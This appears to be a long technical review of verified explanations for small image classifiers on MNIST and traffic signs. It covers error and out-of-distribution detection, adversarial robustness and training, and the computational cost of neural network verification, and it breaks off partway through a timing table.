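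The VeriX+ team compared explanation size with the confidence baseline on 500 correctly and 500 wrongly classified MNIST digits, and on a sample of the same design covering ten kinds of sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They describe size as competitive with confidence on both datasets, but it takes many verifier runs to compute.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar known cases, then used both signals together to classify each prediction as right or wrong. It learned from 700 of the 1,000 images and was tested on the other 300. It was correct for 82% of the digits and 73% of the traffic signs. Other kinds of classifier did about equally well, including a support vector machine that reached 83% and 75%. With only 300 test images, a difference of one or two points means little.

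These results show that confidence and explanation size together carry information about errors, but not how much size contributes, since a classifier given only confidence might have come close to 82%. Measuring size's contribution would require training the same classifier on the same images with and without size as an input.

Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions also makes the task look easier than it would be in use. The ordinary fully connected network misclassifies about 62 digits in 1,000. Suppose a detector flags 82% of the misclassified digits and 18% of the correctly classified ones, which is one way to reach 82% accuracy on a balanced sample. Out of 1,000 ordinary digits, it would flag about 51 that were misclassified and 169 that were correctly classified, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. For a network that misclassifies only 10 digits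 in 1,000, about 96% of the warnings would be false. The AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so it is useful for comparing detectors but is little help in estimating how many warnings a person would have to check.

Even a perfect measure of non-robustness would miss some errors. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, make the general point that an image near the decision boundary can lie on either side of it, so a non-robustness score doesn't show whether the label is wrong. A robust label can also be wrong. One of the 300 misclassified originals in the VeriX+ comparison was robust, and its empty explanation would have made it look entirely safe.

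The meaning of an explanation's size can also depend on how researchers define explanations. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses sufficient input subsets, small groups of pixels that keep the network confident in its label when all other pixels are hidden. The paper measures the percentage by which these subsets are larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. A tiny subset may mean that a small piece of background is enough to make the network confident, which is worrying, whereas a tiny verified explanation means that most pixels can change slightly without affecting the label. Findings about the size of one kind of explanation therefore don't apply to the other.

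### Images that are not digits

A digit classifier returns a digit for any image, even a photograph of a truck. VeriX+ tested whether explanation size can reveal such non-digit images (out-of-distribution examples). It took 300 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, cropped the colour images to the size of a digit, converted them to greyscale, and gave all 900 images to the convolutional MNIST network.

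The foreign images had clearly larger explanations. Using explanation size to detect them gave an AUROC of 93% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 98% for traffic signs, both higher than with maximum softmax probability. This is the best evidence that explanation size can provide information that confidence does not. ReLU networks can assign very high probabilities to images unlike anything in their training data, and a high probability for "8" does not guarantee that the prediction stays "8" when a photograph changes slightly.

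However, the size of the explanation may partly reflect how grey the image is. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and equal weights, the limits of the pixel range cut the reach from 7.84 to 4.17 for a black-and-white digit. A photograph is mostly grey pixels, so it would keep nearly the full 7.84. If the verifier keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, a photograph will tend to need a larger explanation than a digit even if the network treats both alike.

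A much simpler detector would probably also do well here. Most of a digit image is pure black, but few photographs are mostly black, so counting black pixels might separate the two almost perfectly. Handwritten letters would be a harder and more useful test because they share the digits' strokes and black background. VeriX+ presents the experiment as an example of how explanations can be used, and does not claim to outperform the best detectors of foreign images.

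The idea of using one signal to detect several kinds of problem image predates VeriX. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) connects research on misclassified, foreign, corrupted and adversarial images, and claims to be the first work to detect all four with a single approach. The VeriX+ results cover misclassified and foreign images. For perturbed images, the published evidence consists of averages and Li's plot. Li's list of future work includes larger networks, other datasets and a proper test of how well explanation size predicts errors and attacks.

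### An attacker who knows about the detector

Size does provide one guarantee against attacks. Suppose that x′ is an adversarial example of x within a budget of ε.

The original x also lies within ε of x′, because distance is the same in both directions.

The network labels x and x′ differently, so x′ is non-robust at ε, and its explanation can't be empty.

An empty explanation therefore proves that no attack within the same budget changed the label. This holds for any network and any attack, even one designed to evade the detector. The VeriX+ results are consistent with this, since none of the 600 perturbed images in the ordinary network's table was robust. But a non-empty explanation does not indicate an attack, because 96% of the correctly classified original images also have one.

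The guarantee doesn't prevent an attacker from making the explanation small. In the nine-pixel example, an input with a margin of 0.4 has a smallest explanation of six pixels at a budget of 0.1. The full attack lowers the score by 2.2, which produces the wrong label with a margin of 1.8. Fixing only the pixel with weight 5 then guarantees the wrong label, because the other eight can move the score by at most 1.7. The smallest explanation therefore shrinks from six pixels to one, the opposite of what Li usually observed.

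In this linear example, the full attack on an input with margin m gives the wrong label a margin of 2.2 − m. The attacked image is therefore closer to the boundary than the original if m is above 1.1, half the reach, and further away if m is below 1.1. The second case may account for some of the seven digits in Li's sample whose explanations did not grow.

An attack with a larger budget than the detector's can remove the signal completely. If each of the nine pixels may change by 0.2, the attack lowers the score of the input with a margin of 1.5 to −2.9. Changes of 0.1 can then raise the score by only 2.2, so the image is robust under its wrong label, and a detector that uses a budget of 0.1 finds an empty explanation.

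The perturbed images in both studies came from a much weaker kind of attack. VeriX+ computed them on a network with two layers of 30 units and then tested them on the smaller network. The steepest direction for one network is only roughly the steepest for the other, so these images probably end up nearer to the second network's boundary than images from a direct attack would. An attacker with access to the network could also run PGD past the boundary until the wrong label has a comfortable margin. The large explanations of the perturbed digits may partly reflect attacks too weak to push the images further past the boundary.

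The same weakness affects detectors that need less computation. Ngnawé and colleagues note that their adversarial examples had margins well below the detection thresholds, but their attack looks for the nearest point with a different label, so the examples it finds have small margins by design. They leave specially crafted images to future work and list adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account, as a limitation of their method.

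### Cheaper ways to measure fragility

The most direct measure of fragility is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example:

distance(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖∞ for which label(x′) ≠ label(x).

An image is robust at a budget of ε if the distance to its nearest adversarial example is larger than ε. Unlike explanation size, this distance can rank both robust and non-robust images, and it doesn't depend on a chosen budget or pixel order. An adversarial example found by an attack gives an upper limit on the distance, because the nearest one can't be further away. A verifier gives a lower limit when it proves robustness at some budget. If the distance is between 0 and 0.5, a complete verifier could find it to within 0.001 in nine runs by halving the range after each run. Each run leaves all pixels free and can be slow, but the original VeriX procedure needs 784 runs.

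| Signal | Work for one digit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | One run of the network | Ignores how steeply the scores change with the pixels |
| Margin | One run of the network | Has the same blind spot |
| Margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes | One run and a gradient for each rival digit | Becomes unreliable when ReLUs switch within the budget |
| Distance found by an attack | Many runs and gradients | May be too large |
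| Distance found by a verifier | About nine verifier runs | Some runs may end undecided |
| Explanation size | Up to 784 verifier runs | Depends on the budget, the pixel order and the spread of the weights |

The margin is by far the best studied of the signals that take little compute. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its margins rank all images in the same order as their distances. They prove that the margin can detect non-robust images perfectly at every budget if and only if the network is margin-consistent. If the two rankings agree, then for any budget ε, some margin threshold separates the images with distances up to ε from the rest. If the rankings disagree on two images, then at a budget between their distances, the non-robust image has a larger margin than the robust one, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

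The earlier input with halved weights breaks this condition. Its margin is 1.5, the same as the original input's, but its distance is 0.136 instead of 0.068. Margin consistency therefore requires the slopes to be similarly steep across images. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the condition holds when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead towards the boundary. A general limit on how fast the network's output can change is not enough, because the output could change more slowly than the limit around some images, which could then have a small margin at a large distance.

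They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled point, using an attack that searches for that point. The margin detected non-robust images with an AUROC between about 93% and 98% on 30 of the 32 networks. On the other two, it was 83.30% and 67.49%.

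A high AUROC can still mean many false warnings. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 95.36%, but a threshold high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust images also flagged 23% of the robust ones. You also can't tell from a network's robust accuracy whether the margin works. The network with an AUROC of 67.49% had a robust accuracy of 41%, slightly higher than the 37% of the network with an AUROC of 95.36%.

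Ngnawé and colleagues improved the results for the two exceptions by training a small extra network to estimate distance using the main network's last hidden layer. They trained it on 5,000 images whose distances had already been estimated. This raised the AUROC from 67.49% to 88.49% for one exception and from 83.30% to 93.66% for the other. So these networks did contain information about distance that the margin didn't reflect well.

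None of these networks classifies handwritten digits, and all were adversarially trained. For an ordinary network, detecting non-robust images is almost pointless because nearly all of them are non-robust. In the VeriX+ comparison, 96% of the correctly classified originals were. It is still useful to grade how robust the images are, and explanation size might help with that. But the margin and the distance can also grade them, and a comparison of all three on the same digits is missing.

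Ngnawé and colleagues propose using the margin to decide which images to attack thoroughly or verify formally. This filter saves a lot of computation on large networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report that a verified explanation still takes around an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters. Checking the margin can flag a suspicious digit with almost no computation, and a verifier can confirm that the digit is non-robust. An explanation is needed only to find out which pixels keep the label from changing, and its size then requires no extra computation.

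## Why networks rely on fragile pixels, and what adversarial training changes

The ordinary digit network tested with VeriX+ classifies about 94% of test digits correctly, yet 96% of the correctly classified digits in the sample are non-robust at a budget of 0.05. Ordinary training can produce both results because it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on unaltered images, and even pixels that barely differ between two digits help lower it if there are enough of them.

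### Many faint pixels against one strong pixel

Suppose a classifier has to tell two digits apart, and we measure each pixel from the midpoint between its averages for the two digits. A pixel in the middle of a stroke averages 0.3 for one digit and −0.3 for the other, with an overall standard deviation of 0.45. Each of 100 fainter pixels averages only 0.02 or −0.02, with an overall standard deviation of 0.1. If the pixels vary independently within each digit and follow bell curves, a classifier that goes by the sign of the value or sum gets these results:

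| Pixels used | Correct | Correct after the worst shift of 0.1 per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stroke pixel | 81% | 72% |
| One faint pixel | 58% | 21% |
| Sum of the 100 faint pixels | 98% | about 0% |

A single faint pixel is hardly better than guessing. In the sum, most of the random variation cancels, so the two digits average 2 and −2 with a typical variation of only about 1. But an attack that shifts each faint pixel by 0.1 shifts the sum by 10. (Neighbouring pixels in real digits vary together, so 100 of them would help less than this.)

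Faint pixels can also receive surprisingly large weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse two bell-shaped classes that mirror each other around zero. If the pixels are independent, the best classifier in this model gives pixel j the weight

wⱼ = μⱼ / σⱼ²,

where μⱼ is the pixel's average for one class and σⱼ² is its variance within a class. In the example, the stroke pixel has a weight of 0.3/0.1125, or 2.67, and a faint pixel has a weight of 0.02/0.0096, or 2.08. The faint pixel's averages are 15 times closer together, but its weight is nearly 80% as large because it varies so little. Pixels near the edge of a digit image are similar. They are almost always black, so a trace of ink there can be good evidence, and an attack can add such traces to hundreds of pixels at once.

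### Useful features that an attack can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues extend this idea from pixels to features. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, they define:

- a useful feature: the average of y · f(x) is above zero;
- a robust feature: the average of y · f(x + δ) is still above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for each image;
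- a useful non-robust feature: f is useful, but the attacker can push that average below zero.

The stroke pixel has a usefulness of 0.67, which falls to 0.44 under attack, so it is a robust feature. The sum of the faint pixels is more useful, at 0.90, but falls to −3.6 under attack, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, because its loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label of unaltered images.

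Ilyas and colleagues claim that real image collections contain many useful non-robust features, and that adversarial examples arise because networks learn them. To test this, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each photograph.
3. Change the photograph slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
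4. Store the changed photograph with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored photographs only, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

They chose the targets in two ways, either at random for each photograph or by a fixed rule that assigns every photograph of one class the same other class. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

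| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the hardest test because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the small changes some patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

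A companion experiment removed non-robust features. For each original training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted photographs produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network's last hidden layer to make the adjustments, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the training data can make a network fragile even when the training method stays the same. All of these experiments used photographs, not digits.

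### Features, bugs and leaked information

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) points out that the small changes may also contain faint traces of robust features. He finds these traces can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that a network reached with random targets. They are less likely to explain the accuracy with fixed targets, where the much stronger visible features point to the wrong class.

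*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that avoid features shared with other networks. Each step changes the image to push the attacked network towards the target class while keeping the correct label on ten other networks. At a budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with fixed targets. The new network classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly after training on PGD examples, and 2.5% after training on examples from his attacks.

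Some adversarial examples are accidents of one network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs and argues for treating them separately. Ilyas and colleagues accept that they exist, but argue that useful non-robust features would leave networks vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also note that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. This fits their view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same features.

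Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, we can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images and differs only on images that never occur. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so saying that one has them is not very informative. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuition, but they argue that features constructed this way could not have produced their experimental results. That answer is mostly convincing for the photographs, because nothing would lead a network trained from scratch to learn the same artificial construction.

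Nakkiran also shows that a network can become fragile by overfitting noise in its training images and labels, even when the task has no non-robust features. He trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on a tenth of the images. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The trained network had memorized the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust classifier.

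In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, the reply that used digits, Wallace (2019) trained a network on MNIST to 99.1% accuracy and had it label the images in Fashion-MNIST, which are small greyscale pictures of clothing. The labels make no sense to a person. For example, a dress may be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concludes that labels produced by a trained network carry information about that network, and that learning from mislabelled adversarial examples is a special case of this. Ilyas and colleagues answer that this information consists of useful features, in line with their own hypothesis.

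Wallace's result weakens the original experiment as evidence about small perturbations, since a network can learn from wrong labels with no perturbation at all. It doesn't show whether faint pixels in digits are predictive. The best clue about that is that attacks on digits transfer between networks. The perturbed digits that Li built on one MNIST network also fooled another most of the time. If the weaknesses came from chance details of each network's weights, the second network should have been largely unaffected.

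Fragile features may also be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In a digit, the equivalent might be the grey edge of a stroke, which helps identify the digit but which a small change can erase.

### Features that share the same units

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause inside the network. They propose that networks pack too many features into too few units, which researchers call superposition. When there are more features than units, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. An attack can combine many of these small side effects.

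Superposition can give weight to pixels that seem unrelated to the choice between two digits. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, "3" has the direction (1, 0) and "5" has (0, 1). There is no separate direction left for "8", so it has (0.8, 0.6). Increasing the evidence for "8" by 1 then raises the score of "3" by 0.8 and that of "5" by 0.6, so the lead of "3" over "5" grows by 0.2. An attacker who wants the label "5" will therefore also weaken pixels that suggest an "8". With a third unit, "8" could have the direction (0, 0, 1), and its pixels would no longer affect the lead.

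In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task where they could recompute the true class after every change. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

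The match was less consistent on photographs. In CIFAR-10 networks with two units before the ten class scores, the overlaps between classes predicted the attacks' side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units the correlation was 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

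Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per unit in small models that compress 100 features into 20 units. In networks that classify ImageNet photographs, they had to measure superposition indirectly, and the results also suggested that adversarial training reduced it.

The main evidence from digits goes against the simplest version of this account. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively represents in networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured each feature's share pᵢ of the layer's total activity and computed

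F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise this ratio when the task is simple and the network has ample capacity, but lowers it when the task is hard or capacity is limited. Robustness improves even when the ratio rises. If superposition caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the ratio. The number of features alone therefore can't explain how fragile a network is, though the way they overlap still might.

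### Training on attacked digits

Adversarial training changes what the loss measures. Instead of the loss on the original image x, the network minimizes the loss on the worst permitted version of it:

minimize the average of max loss(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD supplies an approximation. The procedure is:

1. Take a batch of training digits with their correct labels.
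2. Run PGD against the current network to find a damaging change to each digit.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network assigns the correct labels to the changed digits.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

For a linear classifier, the worst change lowers the lead by ε Σ |wⱼ|, so adversarial training must raise the lead that remains after this deduction. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.1, each unit of weight on a faint pixel adds 0.02 to the average lead, but an attack can subtract 0.1. A unit of weight on the stroke pixel adds 0.3, which is more than the attack can subtract. Training therefore pushes the faint pixels' weights towards zero and keeps the stroke pixel. This robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered digits, because the stroke pixel alone gets 81% of them right, compared with 98% for the faint pixels together.

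Adversarial training dates back to the first work on adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues tried to improve a small MNIST network's accuracy on ordinary digits by mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into its training data. The network reached a test error below 1.2%.

On MNIST, a network can also become robust by learning to round pixels towards black or white. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) calls the dataset a special case for this reason. Robustness gained this way is weak evidence that the network has learned better features.

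The network in the VeriX+ experiments probably couldn't use this shortcut. Its first layer has only ten units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels before its ReLU, so it can't threshold pixels one by one. Any gain in robustness has to come mainly from different weights.

### What happens to verified explanations

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this small network both normally and adversarially in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an earlier version of the VeriX+ paper. For the adversarial version, they attacked a random half of the training digits after each pass through the data and mixed the results with the other half. Accuracy on perturbed test digits rose from 23.66% to 82.66%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 93.76% to 92.85%.

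They then computed explanations at a budget of 0.05 for 300 digits in each group. The average sizes leave out robust digits.

| Digits | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, adversarial training | Pixels, ordinary training | Pixels, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, correct label | 4% | 52.3% | 177.20 | 128.22 |
| Original, wrong label | 0.3% | 2% | 398.85 | 311.14 |
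| Perturbed, correct label | 0% | 6.7% | 466.30 | 298.57 |
| Perturbed, wrong label | 0% | 0.3% | 562.07 | 536.41 |

The largest change is in the share of robust digits. For correctly read originals, the average explanation shrinks by 28% if we compare only the digits that are still non-robust. If robust digits count as zero, the average falls by 64%, from about 170 pixels to 61.

The smaller explanations after adversarial training show that fewer pixels must stay fixed to protect the label. Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network needs to pay attention to fewer pixels, but the measurements don't quite show that. A robust digit has an empty explanation, yet the network still uses the digit's pixels to classify it. An explanation also shrinks if the network keeps using the same pixels with a larger margin relative to its weights.

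Li's poster reports a much smaller average for correctly read originals after adversarial training, 44.68 pixels instead of 128.22. The two studies report identical accuracies for the adversarially trained network, so they probably used the same one. Most of the difference disappears if Li counted robust digits as zero:

| Digits, adversarial training | VeriX+, robust digits left out | VeriX+, robust digits as zero | Li |
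| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, correct label | 128.22 | 61 | 44.68 |
| Original, wrong label | 311.14 | 305 | 319.42 |
| Perturbed, correct label | 298.57 | 279 | 268.63 |
| Perturbed, wrong label | 536.41 | 535 | 549.92 |

The poster doesn't state how it treats robust digits, but the middle column matches the poster's first row far better than the left column does. The remaining difference could come from Li's smaller groups of 100 digits.

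The shares of robust digits are harder to reconcile. Li found 84 robust digits among 100 test samples after adversarial training, compared with 2 before it. In VeriX+, the share was 52.3% of 300 correctly read digits. Counting only correct predictions should raise the share, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of more than 30 points between two random samples. One group may contain easier digits, or the verifier may have run out of time more often in one study. Neither study describes how it picked these digits.

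If 52.3% is representative, only about 49% of all test digits are both correctly classified and robust at 0.05. A perfect attack within that budget would cut accuracy to about 49%, far below the 82.66% measured on digits that Wu and colleagues had perturbed using another network. If Li's sample is representative instead, accuracy under a perfect attack would be around 80%.

Adversarial training also makes robustness a more useful sign of a correct label. If the VeriX+ shares held across all 10,000 test digits, about 4,870 would be robust for the adversarially trained network, and only 14 of those, or 0.3%, would be misread. The error rate among the remaining digits would be about 14%. For the ordinary network, fewer than 400 digits would be robust, so checking for robustness would help with very few of them. These estimates are rough because the 2% of misread digits that were robust was only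 six images.

Adversarial training hardly shortens the explanations for digits that are still misread under attack. They average 536 pixels, more than two thirds of the image, compared with 562 for the ordinary network. The training moves many digits away from the decision boundary, but those that the attack still pushes across seem to end up close to it.

### Gradients that look more like the digit

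The gradient of a score shows how the score responds to each pixel, and we can display this gradient as an image. Ilyas and colleagues report that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues observed that these images tend to look more meaningful for adversarially trained networks. For a digit, the image would show strokes instead of scattered dots.

The model with two bell-shaped classes offers an explanation. For attacks limited by straight-line distance, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training leaves the learned class averages unchanged but replaces each variance σ² with a larger one:

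σᵣ² = σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4),

where c is a positive number that depends on the budget. With c = 0.05, the variance of the stroke pixel in the earlier example rises from 0.1125 to 0.2, and that of a faint pixel rises from 0.0096 to 0.077. Their weights become 1.5 and 0.26, so a faint pixel now has about 17% of the stroke pixel's weight instead of 78%. The weights, which are also the gradient, move closer to the plain difference between the average images of the two digits, and that difference looks like strokes.

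Later work treats the finding as established. Stevinson and colleagues describe it as a property of adversarially trained networks and cite four papers from 2019 to 2023. Conversely, Bereska and colleagues point to evidence that smoothing a network's gradients or heatmaps to make them easier to interpret can make the network more robust. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights can also produce interpretable gradients. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers this way, and the weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7.

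Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. The scattered background pixels in an ordinary network's verified explanation may therefore accurately describe what keeps its label from changing. Replacing them with a tidy outline of the digit would make the explanation easier to read but less accurate.

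### When a network ignores too much

Adversarial training relies on the assumption that no permitted change turns the digit into a different one. If a change does, training still teaches the network to give the original label, which is now wrong. As a result, the network can keep its label when people see a different digit, a failure researchers call excessive invariance.

The linear example shows how this can happen. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training discards the faint pixels and keeps the stroke pixel. At a budget of 0.4, each unit of weight on the stroke pixel still adds 0.3 to the average lead, but it now lets the perturbation subtract 0.4, so training discards that pixel too. If the pixel belongs to the stroke that separates a "4" from a "9", the network loses the evidence that people use.

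In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, the network that agreed with people on only 12% of hand-altered digits was excessively invariant at a budget of 0.4. VeriX+ uses a budget of 0.05, at which changes are too faint to turn one digit into another for most people, so excessive invariance is unlikely to matter much. A robust label can still be wrong at this budget if the network misread the original digit. Only one of the 300 misread originals was robust after ordinary training, compared with six after adversarial training. For those six, the verifier proves that no change within the budget can alter the label, so none can correct it.

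## What verified explanations cost and how far they scale

The time needed to explain one digit depends on how many verifier runs the procedure needs and how hard each run is. The procedure can need hundreds of runs, and a single run can take impractically long.

### Inside a verifier

A verifier starts by computing a lower bound on the predicted digit's lead within the region. If this bound isn't above zero, the verifier has to compute a tighter one.

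A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Both pixels have the value 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1. With d₁ and d₂ for the changes, a₁ and a₂ for the inputs to the two hidden units, and a single rival,

a₁ = 10d₁ + 10d₂

a₂ = 10d₁ − 10d₂

lead = 2.5 − max(0, a₁) − max(0, a₂)

The interval method considers each unit separately. Both units have inputs between −2 and 2, so their outputs lie between 0 and 2. This gives a lower bound on the lead of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to prove that the label stays the same. The bound is too pessimistic because the two units can't output 2 at the same time. The first does so only if d₂ is 0.1, and the second only if d₂ is −0.1.

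Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. For an input a between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line is

max(0, a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l).

Here the line is a/2 + 1. At a = 0 it equals 1 although the unit returns 0, so it loses some precision. The two lines add up to (5d₁ + 5d₂ + 1) + (5d₁ − 5d₂ + 1) = 10d₁ + 2. The second pixel's change cancels, so the sum is at most 3 and the lead is at least −0.5. This bound is closer to the true minimum, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that the label stays the same. DeepPoly, the incomplete verifier in the VeriX comparison, uses lines of this kind and stops without an answer if they don't produce a proof.

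A complete verifier continues by splitting the problem into cases:

1. If the first unit is off, it returns 0 and the second returns at most 2, so the lead is at least 0.5.
2. If the first unit is on, the bound on the lead is still −0.5, so the verifier splits this case by the second unit.
3. If both units are on, their outputs add up to 20d₁, which is at most 2, and the lead is at least 0.5.
4. If the first is on and the second is off, the sum is again at most 2, and the lead is at least 0.5.

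Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If the verifier proves every case, the label holds throughout the region. Between splits, the verifier also runs attacks, and it stops if it finds an image in the region with a different label.

### Why no verifier is always fast

Only hidden units whose input can be either positive or negative within the region need splitting, but n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Twenty such units can give about a million cases, and 100 can give about 10³⁰. Good bounds settle many cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

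Wu and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Here a solution is an image that the network labels differently, which can be checked by running the network once.

The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Let a white pixel mean true and a black one false, and let every pixel range from 0 to 1. For this clause the network can compute

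score = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if some part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Grey pixels could cheat, since setting every pixel to 0.5 gives each three-part clause a full score. So the network also subtracts a − max(0, 2a − 1) for every pixel a, an amount that is zero only for pure black or white.

A solution to a puzzle with m clauses gives a total of m. If the puzzle has no solution, rounding the pixels to black or white always leaves some clause unsatisfied. Grey pixels can raise that clause's score, but the subtraction takes away at least as much, so the total never exceeds m − 1. If the label changes when the total passes m − 0.5, an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

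Verifiers have time limits because of this worst case, but it does not mean that every digit is hard to verify. Replacing VeriX's complete verifier with DeepPoly, an incomplete one, made its digit explanations over 80% larger and cut the average time only from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs, it saved no time.

### Fewer checks per digit

VeriX makes 784 checks per digit image, and each check can need nine solver queries, one for each of the other labels. One image can therefore require up to 7,056 queries. In VeriX+, Wu and colleagues reduced this work in three ways.

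Checking the runner-up label first saves time when a check fails. If letting a pixel vary can change the label, the new label is usually the runner-up, so the first query is often enough. A successful check still has to rule out all nine rival labels. On the convolutional MNIST network, about 678 of the 784 checks succeed, so checking the runner-up first reduces the running time by only 9%. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, more than half the pixels fail the check and end up in the explanation, and the reduction is 31%.

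Testing pixels in batches saves much more computation. The binary search divides the ordered list of pixels in half and tests whether the first half can vary along with the pixels already freed. If so, that one check frees the entire half. If not, the search divides that half again. It then treats the second half the same way. With a complete verifier, this produces the same explanation as testing one pixel at a time, because a batch passes only if each of its pixels would have passed in turn.

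Whether binary search saves checks depends on how the irrelevant pixels are grouped. In the nine-pixel example with a margin of 1.5, visiting pixels with small weights first puts the seven irrelevant pixels at the front, and binary search needs six checks instead of nine. Visiting pixels with large weights first scatters the irrelevant pixels, and binary search needs ten checks.

QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm by Ulrich Junker that Wu and colleagues adapted, also divides the list in half. If the first half fails, it tests the second half before looking for single pixels to free in the first. This can free later pixels before earlier ones, so the final explanation may differ. For a digit with 784 pixels, the numbers of checks are:

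| Method | If every pixel is irrelevant | If every pixel is in the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel at a time | 784 | 784 |
| Binary search | 2 | 1,295 |
| QuickXplain | 10 | 1,566 |

(The figure of 1,295 follows the published pseudocode, which skips some redundant checks. The paper's formula gives 1,567 if applied down to single pixels.)

The third change is that VeriX+ orders the pixels using bound propagation instead of trial changes. The table shows the average time per explanation, in seconds, as each change is added. The last row replaces binary search with QuickXplain and keeps the other two changes.

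| Version | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Traffic signs, convolutional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriX | 92.3 | 439.2 | 1,897.6 |
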